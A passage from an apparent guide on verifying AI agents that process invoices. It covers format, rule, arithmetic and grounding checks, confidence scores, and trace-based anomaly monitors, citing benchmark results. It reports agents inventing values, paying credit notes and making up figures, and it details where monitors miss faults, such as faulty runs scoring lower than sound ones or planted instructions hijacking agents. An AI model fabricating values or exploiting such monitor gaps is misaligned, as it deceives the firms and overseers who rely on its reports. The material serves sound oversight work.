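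Newer models still struggle with difficult documents. For *ExtractBench Pro*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) created 100 artificial documents with features such as private terminology, charts and special rules for interpreting figures, and adjusted them until few systems could read them without error. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 extracted the data from 61 of the 100 without a mistake, and Codex with GPT-6 Astra did so for 59.

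### Format

A format check tests whether every required field is present and holds the right kind of value. The amount must be a number, the date must be a real date, and the currency must be on a list. Some fields allow a stricter test. A European bank account number (IBAN) includes two check digits, so a program can detect any single misread character.

Models rarely fail format checks, even when their values are wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting data into a prescribed format. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, produced a valid format 99% of the time, but only 80% of its values were exactly right. The highest share of correct values by any model was 83% on plain text and 67% on transcripts of PDF pages. The scoring was harsh, since "United States" counted as wrong where the answer was "American", and most of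 the questions were about Wikipedia passages. The gap also appears with business documents. In Contextual AI's *ExtractBench* (2026), models produced valid output 90% of the time in one business area, but only 12.5% passed the content test.

Wrong values can look ordinary. *OCR or Not?* (2026), which tests models on real business documents, includes a case where the model returned 8 for an item number of 1. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), small models misread the payee name "Zachary Villegas" as "Zachary Villages". A format check accepts both mistakes, because 8 is a valid item number and "Villages" is a valid string of letters.

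### Rules for each document type

The firm can add rules that depend on what the document is:

| Type | The output must include | The output must not include |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Invoice number, supplier, total, purchase order | A payment above the total |
| Credit note | Number of an earlier invoice from the same supplier | Any payment to the supplier |
| Contract | Names of the parties, start date | An amount to pay now |

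The last rule matters because models tend to fill in whatever fields they are given. Zhang and colleagues describe the typical failure on dense forms as inventing a value for a blank field. Suppose a maintenance contract lists an annual fee of €24,000 and the model enters it as the amount due. The number has the right format and appears in the contract. But the firm owes nothing until the supplier sends an invoice, so only the rule for contracts catches the mistake.

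These rules have to cover the final action as well as the extracted fields. On Tuesday's €1,200 credit note, the model extracted everything correctly but then issued a payment, so a program that checked only the extracted fields would have missed the error.

### Arithmetic

Many fields on a business document depend on each other. The lines should add up to the net total, and the net total plus tax should equal the amount due. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) builds such links into a list of 53 fields covering the document as a whole, its line items and their sub-items. Its program can also calculate a missing value from the others. A firm that fills in values this way should mark them as calculated, because a total computed from the lines isn't evidence that the lines are right.

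Suppose the €640 invoice has two lines, for €400 and €240. If the model reads the second as €210, the lines add up to €610 and the check fails. It also fails if the model leaves out a line. But if the model misreads the line and also changes the total to €610, the check passes. The firm would catch this error only by searching the document for €610 and not finding it.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends reporting the result of each check separately, so that a value with no support in the document isn't missed because the sum happens to be right. It also recommends storing each amount with its currency, its location on the page and whether it is a debit or a credit. Some suppliers print credits as negative numbers. If a model drops every minus sign, −€800 and −€400 become €800 and €400, which still add up to the total because it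 has lost its minus sign too. The firm can check each sign against the separate debit or credit record.

### Grounding

A grounding check searches the source document and any tool results for each figure and name in the output. The program first has to convert values to a common form, or "1.200,00" on a German invoice won't match "1200.00" in the output.

Elkoussy and Perez write the rule for an agent's final answer as:

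∀*e* ∈ ent(*a*), *e* ∈ out(*τ*)

Every item *e* in the answer *a*, such as a name, file path or number, must appear in the output of some tool in the trace *τ*.

They tested this rule on questions about computer code. Three models had to find where functions and classes were defined in 16 public Python projects, using tools to list folders and read files. Each model answered the same 160 questions twice under an ordinary prompt and twice under a strict one, which told it to use only retrieved evidence or refuse to answer. This produced 1,917 valid traces.

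| Model | Prompt | Correct and grounded | Correct, not grounded | Wrong but grounded | Wrong, not grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Ordinary | 3.4% | 7.5% | 48.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Strict | 4.1% | 3.8% | 50.6% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Ordinary | 0.0% | 49.7% | 0.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Strict | 0.3% | 59.4% | 3.4% | 36.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Ordinary | 0.0% | 48.8% | 1.6% | 49.7% |
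| Gemma-4-31B | Strict | 3.4% | 44.7% | 9.7% | 42.2% |

Under the ordinary prompt, the two larger models gave the right answer about half the time, but never with full support from the tools. Elkoussy and Perez think the models were recalling code from their training data. Under this prompt, answers were correct 52% of the time for the most popular projects and 24% for the least popular. This fits their explanation, although popular projects may also differ in size and complexity.

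The strict prompt produced more grounded answers, but for the larger models most of the additional grounded answers were refusals. A refusal contains no names or numbers, so it passes the grounding check automatically. If a model returned only empty fields for an invoice, that output would pass too. A grounding check therefore also needs a format check to confirm that the required fields are filled in.

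A judge model agreed with the rule on 77.6% of traces, only slightly more than chance would produce. The rule marked 20.9% of answers as grounded and the judge marked only 6.4%, and two unrelated raters with those rates would agree about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.09. The judge was stricter because an answer can mention real names and still make an unsupported claim about them.

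Models are unlikely to have seen a private invoice in training, but they can take values from elsewhere in the prompt. If the prompt contains last month's invoice from the same supplier as an example, the model might copy the old bank account number. That number will usually be right, but not if the supplier has changed its account. The firm should therefore compare the output with the current document only, and flag unsupported values even if they are correct.

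It also helps to know where on the page a value came from. An invoice might show a previous balance of €1,200 above the new amount due of €640. If the model pays €1,200, a simple search won't catch the error, because that number is in the document. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the best system scored 85% for returning a correct value with the right page, but only 46% when it also had to mark the right words. The general models and coding agents returned no locations by default, so a firm that uses one has to ask for them or add a program that locates each value in the document.

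### The four checks on one credit note

Suppose Tuesday's credit note is numbered CN-2207. It lists €800 for returned goods and €400 for a pricing error, refers to invoice 5512, and has the supplier's bank account at the bottom. The model can classify it correctly but handle it like an invoice, as it did on Tuesday, or it can misclassify it as an invoice.

| Check | Recognised as a credit note, then paid | Labelled an invoice, then paid |
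|---|---|---|
| Format | Passes: all fields present and valid | Passes: CN-2207 fills the invoice number field |
| Type rules | Fails: a credit note can't lead to a payment | Passes: the program applies the rules for invoices |
| Arithmetic | Passes: €800 + €400 = €1,200 | Passes: €800 + €400 = €1,200 |
| Grounding | Passes: the amount and account are in the document | Passes: the amount and account are in the document |

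Only the type rules reveal Tuesday's mistake. When the model misreads a credit note as an invoice, all four checks pass because the output is valid for an invoice. Searching the document for the word "invoice" wouldn't help, because the credit note refers to the invoice it corrects.

### How often models misread the type

*Multi-domain Multi-modal Document Classification Benchmark with a Multi-level Taxonomy* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 5,990 real documents from Alibaba, nearly all in Chinese. Experts sorted each document into nested categories. The broadest level is the document's function, such as invoice, contract or report. A finer level is its stage in a transaction, which separates an order from a receipt, for example.

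| Model | Right function | Right stage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.8% | 77.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 64.4% |

Telling an invoice from a contract resembles the first task, while telling an invoice from a credit note is probably closer to the second, since both documents come from the same supplier and concern the same goods. But a firm with only three document types has an easier problem than Alibaba's, so it should measure its own error rate.

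The models have more trouble with rare document types. After Ma and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, extra training on these documents, it scored 92% on categories with at least 500 examples but 60% on those with fewer than 100. The models also did better on legal documents, which have distinctive wording, than on marketing and construction documents.

Similar layouts can mislead a classifier. *Multimodal Approaches for Visually-Rich Document Type Classification* (2026) reports that LayoutLMv3, an older model built for documents, labelled 56 invoices as budgets and 53 as forms, probably because all three document types share a template-like look. Ma and colleagues found that the models they trained did best with text alone and got worse when page images or layout information were added.

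### Remedies for a misread type

The firm can have a second classifier identify each document's type without access to the first model's answer. Suppose each misreads 4% of documents. The first model will then mislabel 12 of the 300 daily credit notes. If the two make mistakes independently, the second will also mislabel 4% of those 12, so both will miss a credit note about once every two days. Clerks will have extra work, because the second classifier will also disagree with the first model on about 77 of the 1,920 documents that the first model labelled correctly.

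Mistakes are rarely independent, though. Zhang and colleagues prepared the correct answers for their benchmark with several models from different families, because related models share mistakes. If the second classifier repeats half of the first one's errors on credit notes, six a day will get through. It therefore makes sense for the second classifier to work differently from the first. It could be a simple program that weighs the words in the document.

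Another option is to read the document twice in different ways. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, used GPT-4o for both readings. In the first, the model had to fill in every field on a list. In the second, it scanned the whole document and listed the values that stood out, matched to the fields. The model tends to invent values for missing fields in the first reading and to overlook values that are hard to see in the second, so a disagreement between the two is a sign that something may be wrong.

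A second reading can help with a misread document type only if it doesn't start from the first reading's label. If a credit note was labeled an invoice and the second prompt repeats that label, the model will look for an invoice number and an amount due again. If the model is only asked what the document contains, it is more likely to return "credit note CN-2207" and "corrects invoice 5512".

The firm can also compare the document with earlier ones from the same supplier. If the last 40 invoices had numbers such as 5512, a new document labeled as an invoice but numbered CN-2207 stands out. An invoice for an order that the supplier has already billed in full also stands out. This method doesn't work for new suppliers, and it will raise false alarms when a supplier changes its template or numbering. The firm also has to confirm that the earlier documents were labeled correctly, or past mistakes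 could make a new one look normal.

### Confidence scores

Many systems attach a confidence score to each extracted value, and a firm may want to pay automatically only when the score is high. The score can come from the probabilities the model assigned to the words and digits it produced, from its own estimate of whether the value is correct, or from how often it gives the same answer over repeated readings of the document.

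Kumar compared these methods on real invoices, where GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got about 26% of the values wrong. The AUROC column shows how well each score separated correct values from incorrect ones. Calibration error measures how far the stated confidence is from the share of values that are actually correct. For example, if 70% of the values scored at 0.9 are correct, the gap for that group is 0.2.

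| Score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own estimate | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Word and digit probabilities | 0.705 | 0.245 |
| Agreement among five readings | 0.744 | 0.075 |
| Legibility of the scanned text | 0.896 | 0.197 |
| Kumar's combined score | 0.928 | 0.199 |
| Combined score after recalibration | 0.926 | 0.034 |

With a threshold of 0.5, checks based on the model's own estimate and on the probabilities accepted every value, right or wrong. Checking legibility worked much better because many errors came from poor scans. A model can read a smudged 8 as a 3 with high confidence. Repeating the reading doesn't solve this, since the model may return the same 3 each time.

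The combined score uses 40 measurements, including how legible the scan is and how well the two readings agree. Adding the second reading raised the AUROC from 0.911 to 0.928. But the comparison with the simple scores isn't quite fair, because Kumar trained the combined score on labelled examples. A version trained only on the model's probabilities reached 0.880, so much of the improvement comes from the labelled examples. The test set also had only 267 values.

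Kumar reports that when the system accepted the 80% of values it was most confident in, 99.1% of them were right. This can't be correct if only 73.3% of all values were right, because even if the accepted 80% included every right value, their accuracy would be 73.3/80, or about 92%. The higher figure may apply to a smaller group of values. At any firm, a confidence score can sort errors into the pile for human review, but it doesn't reduce the number of errors the system makes.

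A confidence score can be well calibrated and still not help a firm find wrong values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that reports its average accuracy as the confidence for every answer. If 73% of its values are right and it always reports 73%, its calibration is perfect, but the firm can't use the score to choose which values to check. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) adds that whether a model's stated confidence or its word probabilities look better can depend on the measure used, even for the same answers. Firms should therefore test a score on their own documents and count how many wrong values it would let through.

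A high score for each value also does not show whether the model understood the document. On credit note CN-2207, the model can correctly identify the amount as €1,200, with high confidence, and still treat money the supplier owes the firm as money the firm owes the supplier.

### Recomputing answers from tool results

When an agent gets its figures from tools, a program can check its answer by recomputing it from what the tools returned. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared this approach with a statistical monitor that learns what fault-free runs look like. The monitor often missed content faults. When agents worked from the wrong document, it caught between 0% and 20% of cases, depending on the set of runs, because the agents' behaviour barely changed. Adding measures such as whether a tool's result matched the request raised its overall detection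 of content faults from 27% to 58%.

Dubey then tried two fixed checks. One recomputed the total in the agent's answer from the tool results. The other, called a coverage check, tested whether the agent had made every call the task required.

| Method | Failures caught | Sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recomputed totals and coverage check | 96% | 0 of 63 |
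| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |

Dubey had designed the checks after looking at failures in these same runs, which could make the checks look better than they are. On 120 new runs, with the checks unchanged, recomputing totals caught 54% of failures and both checks together caught 93%. There were no false alarms in 64 sound runs. Together the checks caught all 36 arithmetic errors, but recomputing totals alone found only four of the eight runs in which the agent had made something up.

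There were no false alarms in 63 runs, but a check with a 4.6% false-alarm rate would still have a 5% chance of producing that result. At that rate, the invoice firm would have about 90 false alarms a day. Dubey's tasks were also simpler than accounts work, where discounts, part deliveries and rounding can make a correct total differ from the obvious sum.

A further check tested whether each tool result had a form that the tool can return. For the supplier register, this might be a supplier number, a status of "active" or "inactive", and a yes or no for the bank account. The check flagged none of 1,825 sound runs, and the evidence for a low false-alarm rate is much stronger here because the sample is larger. It caught 46% of the cases where Dubey had deliberately corrupted the information given to the agent, nearly always within one step of the corruption. It missed the rest because the altered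 results still had a valid form.

### Why a plausible wrong value needs an outside reference

Suppose the purchase-order database returns €7,400 for an order that was for €4,700, and the invoice also says €7,400 because the supplier made the same typing error. The model copies the amount correctly, the lines add up, and the figure appears in both sources. The trace would look the same if €7,400 were the true price, so no program that checks only the trace can tell the two cases apart. Dubey reaches the same conclusion about wrong values that have a valid form.

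The same problem arises when the model and the grounding check use the same text copy of a scanned page. If the text-recognition program misread €840 as €640, the model will extract €640 and the check will find that amount in the text copy. A second text-recognition program might read the amount correctly, but it could also make the same mistake on a blurred digit.

The firm therefore needs to check the output against sources that didn't get their information from the document. It could check the price against the signed contract or the original order confirmation, the quantity against the warehouse's record of what arrived, and the bank account against a number that an employee confirmed by phone when the supplier first registered. Checking the bank account this way also protects against a forged invoice that is internally consistent and that the model reads correctly.

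An outside source is no longer an independent check if the same model maintains it. For example, if the model updates the supplier register from incoming invoices, a forged account number could enter the register with one invoice and appear to confirm the next. The firm should require a person to approve any change to the register after confirming it with the supplier, using contact details that were on file before the invoice arrived.

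## Spotting an unusual path in a single run

A written rule catches only the departures that somebody thought to forbid, and no firm can list every way its model might go wrong. Many workflows also have no complete rulebook. A program can fill part of this gap by using traces of thousands of earlier runs to learn which steps usually follow which, then flagging a run that does something else. In their survey of agent logs, Wang and colleagues distinguish between monitors that use earlier runs to learn what is abnormal and monitors that use regularities specified in advance.

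### Building a map of past runs

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, turn past traces into an automaton, which is a map of the points a run can reach (states) and the moves between them (transitions). They tried the method on twelve public sets of agent traces from areas such as coding, web browsing and customer service.

The program first reduces each trace to named activities. The invoice firm would have seven: identify type, extract fields, check supplier, match purchase order, choose route, pay, and transfer to a clerk or manager.

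It then arranges the runs in a prefix tree, where runs share a branch for as long as their steps are the same. Suppose the firm's record holds three kinds of invoice run:

| Kind of run | Steps |
|---|---|
| Paid | Identify, extract, check, match, choose route, pay |
| Transferred | Identify, extract, check, match, choose route, transfer |
| Reread, then paid | Identify, extract, check, extract, check, match, choose route, pay |

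In the last kind of run, the model misread the supplier number, the register had no match for it, and the model read the invoice again. The paid and transferred runs share a branch for five steps, and the reread run leaves that branch after the first supplier check. The tree has 12 points besides the start. It reproduces the past runs exactly, which makes it a poor guide to new ones. If the model had to read an invoice three times, for example, that run's path would not be in the tree.

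The program therefore merges all points with the same last activity. The two "extract" points on the reread branch become one state, as do the two "check" points, and the repeated reading becomes a loop that a run can repeat any number of times. The firm's map shrinks to eight states, one for each activity and one for the start.

Finally, to remove one-off digressions, the program drops any transition that occurred only once in the whole record, unless it is the only way out of its state.

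The resulting maps had between 7 and 43 states, and each took about a tenth of a second or less to build. For one set of coding runs, this method needed 25 states, while an older method that merges far fewer points needed 59,510. The small maps still captured the order of steps. When Cho and colleagues shuffled the steps of real runs, the automaton rejected at least 99.9% of the shuffled versions.

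They also give a formula for how many runs it takes to see every transition. If there are *r* transitions and each appears in at least a share *p* of runs, then *N* ≥ (1/*p*) ln(*r*/*δ*) runs are enough to see all of them with probability 1 − *δ*. For 51 transitions that each appear in at least 1% of runs, 693 runs give a 95% chance of seeing them all. A single branch that appears in 1% of runs takes 299 runs for the same chance.

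### Scoring a run by its surprise

The map shows which moves have happened before, but a move that happened twice looks the same as one that happened thousands of times. Cho and colleagues therefore estimate the probability that activity *a* comes next when a run is in state *q*:

*P*(*a* | *q*) = (*C*(*q*, *a*) + *α*) / (*N*(*q*) + *α* × *k*)

*C*(*q*, *a*) is the number of times *a* followed *q* in the record, *N*(*q*) is the total number of moves out of *q*, and *k* is the number of activities. They set the smoothing constant *α* to 1, which adds one to the count of every possible move, so a move that has never occurred gets a small probability instead of zero.

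The surprise of a step is −log₂ *P*, measured in bits. Each additional bit means that the step was half as likely. The score of a run is its average surprise, also called cross-entropy:

*CE* = −(1/*T*) × Σ log₂ *P*(*aₜ* | *qₜ*)

The sum covers all *T* steps of the run, and *qₜ* is the state just before step *t*.

Suppose the firm's record covers about three days of invoices and contains 5,000 extractions. A supplier check followed 4,998 of them, and a payment directly followed the other 2.

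| Next activity after "Extract fields" | Times in the record | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check supplier | 4,998 | 4,999/5,007 | 0.002 bits |
| Pay | 2 | 3/5,007 | 10.7 bits |
| Each of the other five | 0 | 1/5,007 | 12.3 bits |

A run that goes straight from extraction to payment has three steps and an average surprise of about 3.6 bits. An ordinary invoice that the model pays automatically averages about 0.1 bits, nearly all of it from the last step, because only 60% of invoices go to automatic payment.

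The two earlier payments without any checks were probably faults as well, and such faults in the record can weaken a monitor. If there had been only one, the program would have dropped the transition from the map, and the new run wouldn't fit. Because there were two, the transition stayed, and a program that tests only whether a run fits the map would let the new payment through, though the run still stands out by its surprise score.

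Averaging can hide an unusual step in a long run. In a run of 100 steps, a single step with 10.7 bits of surprise adds only about 0.1 bits to the average. Cho and colleagues therefore also record the highest surprise of any step, the share of steps with high surprise, and whether surprise changes between the first and second half of the run.

A high score doesn't establish a fault. Similarly, *OpenClawBench* (2026), a benchmark built from real agent runs, includes markers for risky events, such as an action that changes a record, but counts an event as an anomaly only in combination with its context and the outcome.

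### Faults that follow a common path

Merging by last activity has a price. The map keeps no memory of anything before the latest step, so it can lose track of whether a check took place. Suppose the invoice firm's model checks the supplier before matching the purchase order about half the time, and afterwards the other half. Here is a sound run next to Tuesday's €7,300 invoice, which the model paid without a supplier check:

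| Step | Sound run | Surprise | €7,300 invoice | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify type | 0.0 | Identify type | 0.0 |
| 2 | Extract fields | 0.0 | Extract fields | 0.0 |
| 3 | Check supplier | 1.0 | Match purchase order | 1.0 |
| 4 | Match purchase order | 1.0 | Choose route | 1.0 |
| 5 | Choose route | 1.0 | Pay | 0.7 |
| 6 | Pay | 0.7 | | |
| Average | | 0.62 | | 0.55 |

The faulty run gets the lower score. Every pair of neighbouring steps in it also occurs in sound runs, because matching often comes right after extraction and the choice of route often comes right after matching.

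Tests by Cho and colleagues support this. The automaton rejected 77–100% of real runs, depending on the dataset, when they replaced one step with another, and 61–98% when they deleted a step. But it accepts every run that stops too early, because the beginning of a normal run always fits the map. A firm can fix this by adding an "end" activity to each finished trace, so that stopping after "choose route" becomes a rare move.

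A model that used the last two activities would expose the €7,300 invoice. In sound runs, extraction followed by matching always leads to a supplier check, so choosing a route at that point would have a surprise of about 11 bits. But using more past activities divides the same record among more states, leaving fewer examples of each. In Cho and colleagues' data, features built on the last two activities lowered the average AUROC for predicting failure by 0.021. If the firm already knows a check is essential, a written rule is simpler and more reliable.

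The map also leaves out the amount on an invoice. Suppose the firm requires a manager's approval above €10,000, and the model carries out every check on a €48,000 invoice but then sends it to automatic payment. That invoice follows the same path as the €640 invoice and gets the same score. *Detecting Surprising Situations in Event Data* (2022) describes this as the drawback of methods that use only the order of activities.

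To catch such a payment, the firm has to give the monitor the amount and the document type, and estimate separate probabilities for each group. Suppose 250 of the 5,000 invoices were above the limit and the model paid none of them automatically. The estimated probability of an automatic payment in that group is then 1/257, a surprise of 8.0 bits. Without the amount, the same payment has a surprise of 0.7 bits.

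The maximum score is lower for groups with fewer runs. With only 100 contracts on record, a step that has never occurred gets at most 6.7 bits. A single threshold of 10 bits would never flag a contract, so each group needs its own threshold. Splitting the record further, for example by supplier, would leave many groups with too few runs to establish what is normal.

Neural networks can avoid some of this splitting by learning how the values depend on each other. *BINet* (Nolle, Luettgen and colleagues, 2019) trained such a network on ordinary business logs to predict the next activity and its attributes, such as which employee carries it out. The network can flag a single wrong value on an otherwise normal path, such as an unauthorised person performing a routine step. An invoice firm could use the same idea to check patterns that nobody wrote down, such as a supplier always having billed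 in euros.

### How well the scores predict failure

Cho and colleagues tested whether their automata could be used to distinguish failed runs from successful ones. How well a run fit the automaton predicted failure no better than chance (AUROC of about 0.5). Failed runs mostly used the same transitions as successful ones.

Their best results came from a classifier that combined the surprise scores with details of each state, such as how often a run visited it, how long the messages were and how many errors occurred. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 on one set of coding tasks to 0.94 on telecom customer service.

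This classifier learned from runs labelled as successes or failures, so a firm that has only unlabelled traces shouldn't expect 0.94. On one set of coding tasks, a score based only on transition probabilities reached 0.72, the same as the full set of features. On another, it scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, while the full set reached 0.81. The classifier doesn't need many labels. On three of four datasets, a tenth of the training runs was enough to get within 5% of the final AUROC. An accounts department could collect a few hundred labels from its regular audits.

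The labels should come from the firm's own workflow, because the same unusual pattern can mean different things in different workflows. In one set of coding tasks, failed runs returned to earlier states about twice as often as successful ones, typically because the agent was stuck making repeated edits. In web browsing, successful runs returned to earlier states more often than failed ones, perhaps because the agents were exploring.

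A warning during a run would be more useful than one after it ends. Halfway through the coding runs, the features already gave 92% of their final AUROC. Cho and colleagues also built a simple live monitor from two rules, one of which flags an agent that keeps looping. On average, the monitor raised an alarm 32% of the way through a run, and its F1 score was 0.904. But 84% of those runs failed, so flagging every run would have scored slightly higher, at 0.914.

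### Monitors that read the content of steps

Activity labels discard what the agent wrote and the exact values it passed to its tools. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) keeps this content by converting the task and each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A small neural network processes the steps in order and compresses them into 128 numbers, and a second network compresses the task to the same size.

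Advani trained the networks on 5,752 good runs with two goals. The numbers for a task and for its own steps should be close together, and far from those of other runs. The network should also be able to rebuild the original steps from the compressed numbers, which it does badly for a sequence unlike those it has learned from. The training minimises

*L* = *L*(match) + 0.5 × *L*(rebuild)

where the two terms measure how far the network falls short of each goal. For Tuesday's credit note, the matching part could help, since a payment is a poor fit for the task of processing a credit note even if the payment steps are in the usual order.

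The order of steps matters here too. Averaging the embeddings of all steps made the odd ones harder to detect, and standard detectors using these averages reached an F1 score of at most 0.69. Trajectory Guard scored between 0.88 and 0.94 on two test sets with artificial faults. It scored 0.82 with only the matching goal and 0.75 with only the rebuilding goal.

Advani reports that the monitor takes 32 milliseconds per run, at least 17 times faster than the judge models in the comparison. The monitor caught 86% and 92% of the faulty runs in two outside collections, but those contained no sound runs, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The published figures imply that it flagged roughly 5% of sound runs in the artificial test sets, which would be about 100 a day in the invoice firm. Its F1 score fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of more than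 ten.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, instead trained a small language model on over 60,000 runs, half of them with a fault. The faults included wrong reasoning or tool calls, needless loops and detours, and carrying on when the task was already finished or impossible. The model checks the whole trace for faults and identifies the first faulty step, so that an agent can go back to that point.

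| Model | F1, average for sound and faulty runs | Faulty step correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| TrajAD (4 billion parameters) | 82% | 54% |
| Same base model without the training | 70% | 6% |
| Larger model without the training (8 billion) | 68% | 6% |

A model trained without examples of tasks in simulated physical surroundings detected faults in those tasks almost as well as one trained on such examples (83% against 84%). It was much worse at finding the faulty step (38% against 53%). A firm could therefore use such a model to pick out faulty runs before it has many examples of its own, but a clerk would still have to look for the error.

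### Adding up small surprises

Some faults never produce a single striking step. An agent may drift away from its task or repeat itself, and each step looks only slightly odd. Dubey handles this with a running sum known as CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page introduced for industrial inspection in 1954:

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ*₋₁ + *zₜ* − *κ*), starting from *S*₀ = 0

Here *zₜ* is the surprise of step *t* relative to its usual level and spread in healthy runs, and *κ* is an allowance that the program subtracts at every step. Ordinary steps fall below the allowance, so the sum stays at or near zero. Steps slightly above the allowance push the sum up until it crosses a threshold.

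Suppose the allowance is 0.5, the threshold is 3 and an agent starts to repeat itself at step 4:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise *z* | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Running sum *S* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

The alarm comes at step 8. A monitor that compared each step separately with a threshold of 3 would never raise one.

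In Dubey's monitor, the surprise comes from a small neural network that predicts what the next step will look like. The network uses three groups of measurements: the text of the step, the model's confidence in its words, and data about the action, such as the tool, the time taken and any error. Each group has its own running sum, and the monitor uses the highest of the three because averaging them could hide a change in one group. The monitor needs no examples of faults, because Dubey set the threshold by running it on a separate set of healthy runs. Dubey took the highest sum from each run and chose a value that only a fixed share of them, such as 5%, exceeded.

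Dubey's study covers 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, with three ways of building agents, three small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey injected a fault at a known step in many of the runs. The monitor caught 48–100% of loops, depending on the dataset, and 17–100% of cases where one tool error led to others. It caught 66–86% of abrupt goal changes in four of five datasets, but missed slow ones despite the running sum.

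A running sum needs time to build up. Dubey compared the monitor with a simpler one that scores each step separately. The running sum caught 40 percentage points more of the faults when a run continued for at least nine steps after the fault began, but only 9 points more when it continued for three or fewer. An invoice run in the hypothetical firm has only six steps, so scoring each step separately would probably work nearly as well there. Running sums are better suited to a long contract review or a case that goes back and forth with a supplier.

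The monitor had the same limit on 1,882 runs from another research group. It ranked them fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745, but at a threshold meant to allow a 5% false alarm rate, it caught only 4.8% of failures. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the fault.

### Artificial faults as test material

Firms rarely have enough labelled faults to test a monitor. *ERP-RiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding risks in business software, uses a real procurement log of 251,734 records. That log came without labels, so the benchmark adds 500,000 synthetic records with injected faults.

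Nolle and colleagues altered 30% of the cases in their logs in six ways, each of which has a counterpart in the invoice firm:

| Fault | Example in the invoice firm |
|---|---|
| Skip | The supplier check is missing |
| Insert | A step from some other procedure appears |
| Rework | The model matches the purchase order twice |
| Early | The payment comes before the supplier check |
| Late | The supplier check comes after the payment |
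| Attribute | The payment carries the wrong supplier number |

A firm can easily plant faults in its own traces to test a monitor, and it knows exactly where each planted fault is. But real logs usually contain some unlabelled faults already, as Nolle and colleagues acknowledge about theirs. If the monitor finds one of those, the test counts it as a false alarm.

Deleting a line from a log also differs from a model skipping a step, because a model that skips a step might then write that the supplier is unverified or choose a different route. Liu and colleagues deal with this by inserting a fault into a good run and having a language model write the rest. Human reviewers checked 500 of the results and agreed with the labelled fault type in 96% of them and the labelled location in 94.5%.

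A more serious danger is that a monitor learns to recognise how the faults were fabricated. Advani used GPT-5 to insert the faults for Trajectory Guard's main tests and warns that this risks circularity. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. The researchers trained detectors on AgentDrift, a synthetic set of runs, some containing instructions that attackers had planted in the material the agent reads. A detector based on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.999, partly because each category of run came from its own template. For instance, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training runs and under 5% of the attacked ones.

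On a second benchmark, the same detector scored 0.52. None of the five detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance there, although versions trained on the second benchmark reached 0.74 to 0.996. A language model given a ready-made prompt to judge whether each action serves the user's request scored 0.93 without training on either benchmark. These tests concern hijacked agents, and ordinary mistakes may behave differently, but detectors trained to find those mistakes could just as easily learn from templates.

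Test sets also contain a far higher share of faulty runs than is realistic. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven published evaluations, including those of Trajectory Guard and TrajAD, and found that 16–86% of the test runs were faulty or attacked. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of runs were attacks, only 7.6% of its flags would be right. That figure rose to 11.7% when all the sound runs in the test were ordinary, and fell to 3.9% when all of them were harmless runs that are hard to tell from attacks. An accounts department has plenty of unusual but legitimate invoices, so a test on routine ones alone would overstate how often the monitor's flags are right.

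Natural failures can be much harder to spot than injected ones. Dubey collected 30 runs without injected faults, at a setting that makes the model's output more random, and 11 of them failed. Seven stopped without an answer, three contained made-up counts and one mixed in unsupported material. More often than not, the monitors rated a failed run as less suspicious than a healthy one, with AUROCs of 0.31 to 0.42. Even after calibration on healthy runs at the same setting, they flagged 36% of healthy runs. Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is a reason not to rely on injected faults alone. A firm should keep the real faults its audits uncover out of the training data and use them as a separate test.

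### When the model or a tool changes

Cho and colleagues built one automaton from the runs of four models released in 2025 (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on the same customer-service tasks. It fitted every model's test runs perfectly. They conclude that the available paths depend more on the tools, tasks and prompts than on the model, and that the models differ mainly in how often they take each path.

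The perfect fit is less striking because the automaton was built from runs of all four models. In a stricter test, an automaton built from one model's runs could follow 96–99% of the steps in another's, so the new model took only a few new paths.

The probabilities carried over less well. When Cho and colleagues trained a failure classifier on one model and used it on another, the average AUROC fell from 0.877 to 0.786.

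Dubey's monitor lost far more than the automaton when the model changed. After calibration on Qwen2.5 7B, it had an AUROC of 0.527 on runs by Llama 3.1 8B and flagged 75% of the healthy ones, although the tasks, tools and injected faults were the same. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885, so the Llama faults weren't unusually hard to find. The monitor probably lost more than the automaton because it measures wording, timing and the model's certainty, which all change with the model even when the sequence of steps doesn't.

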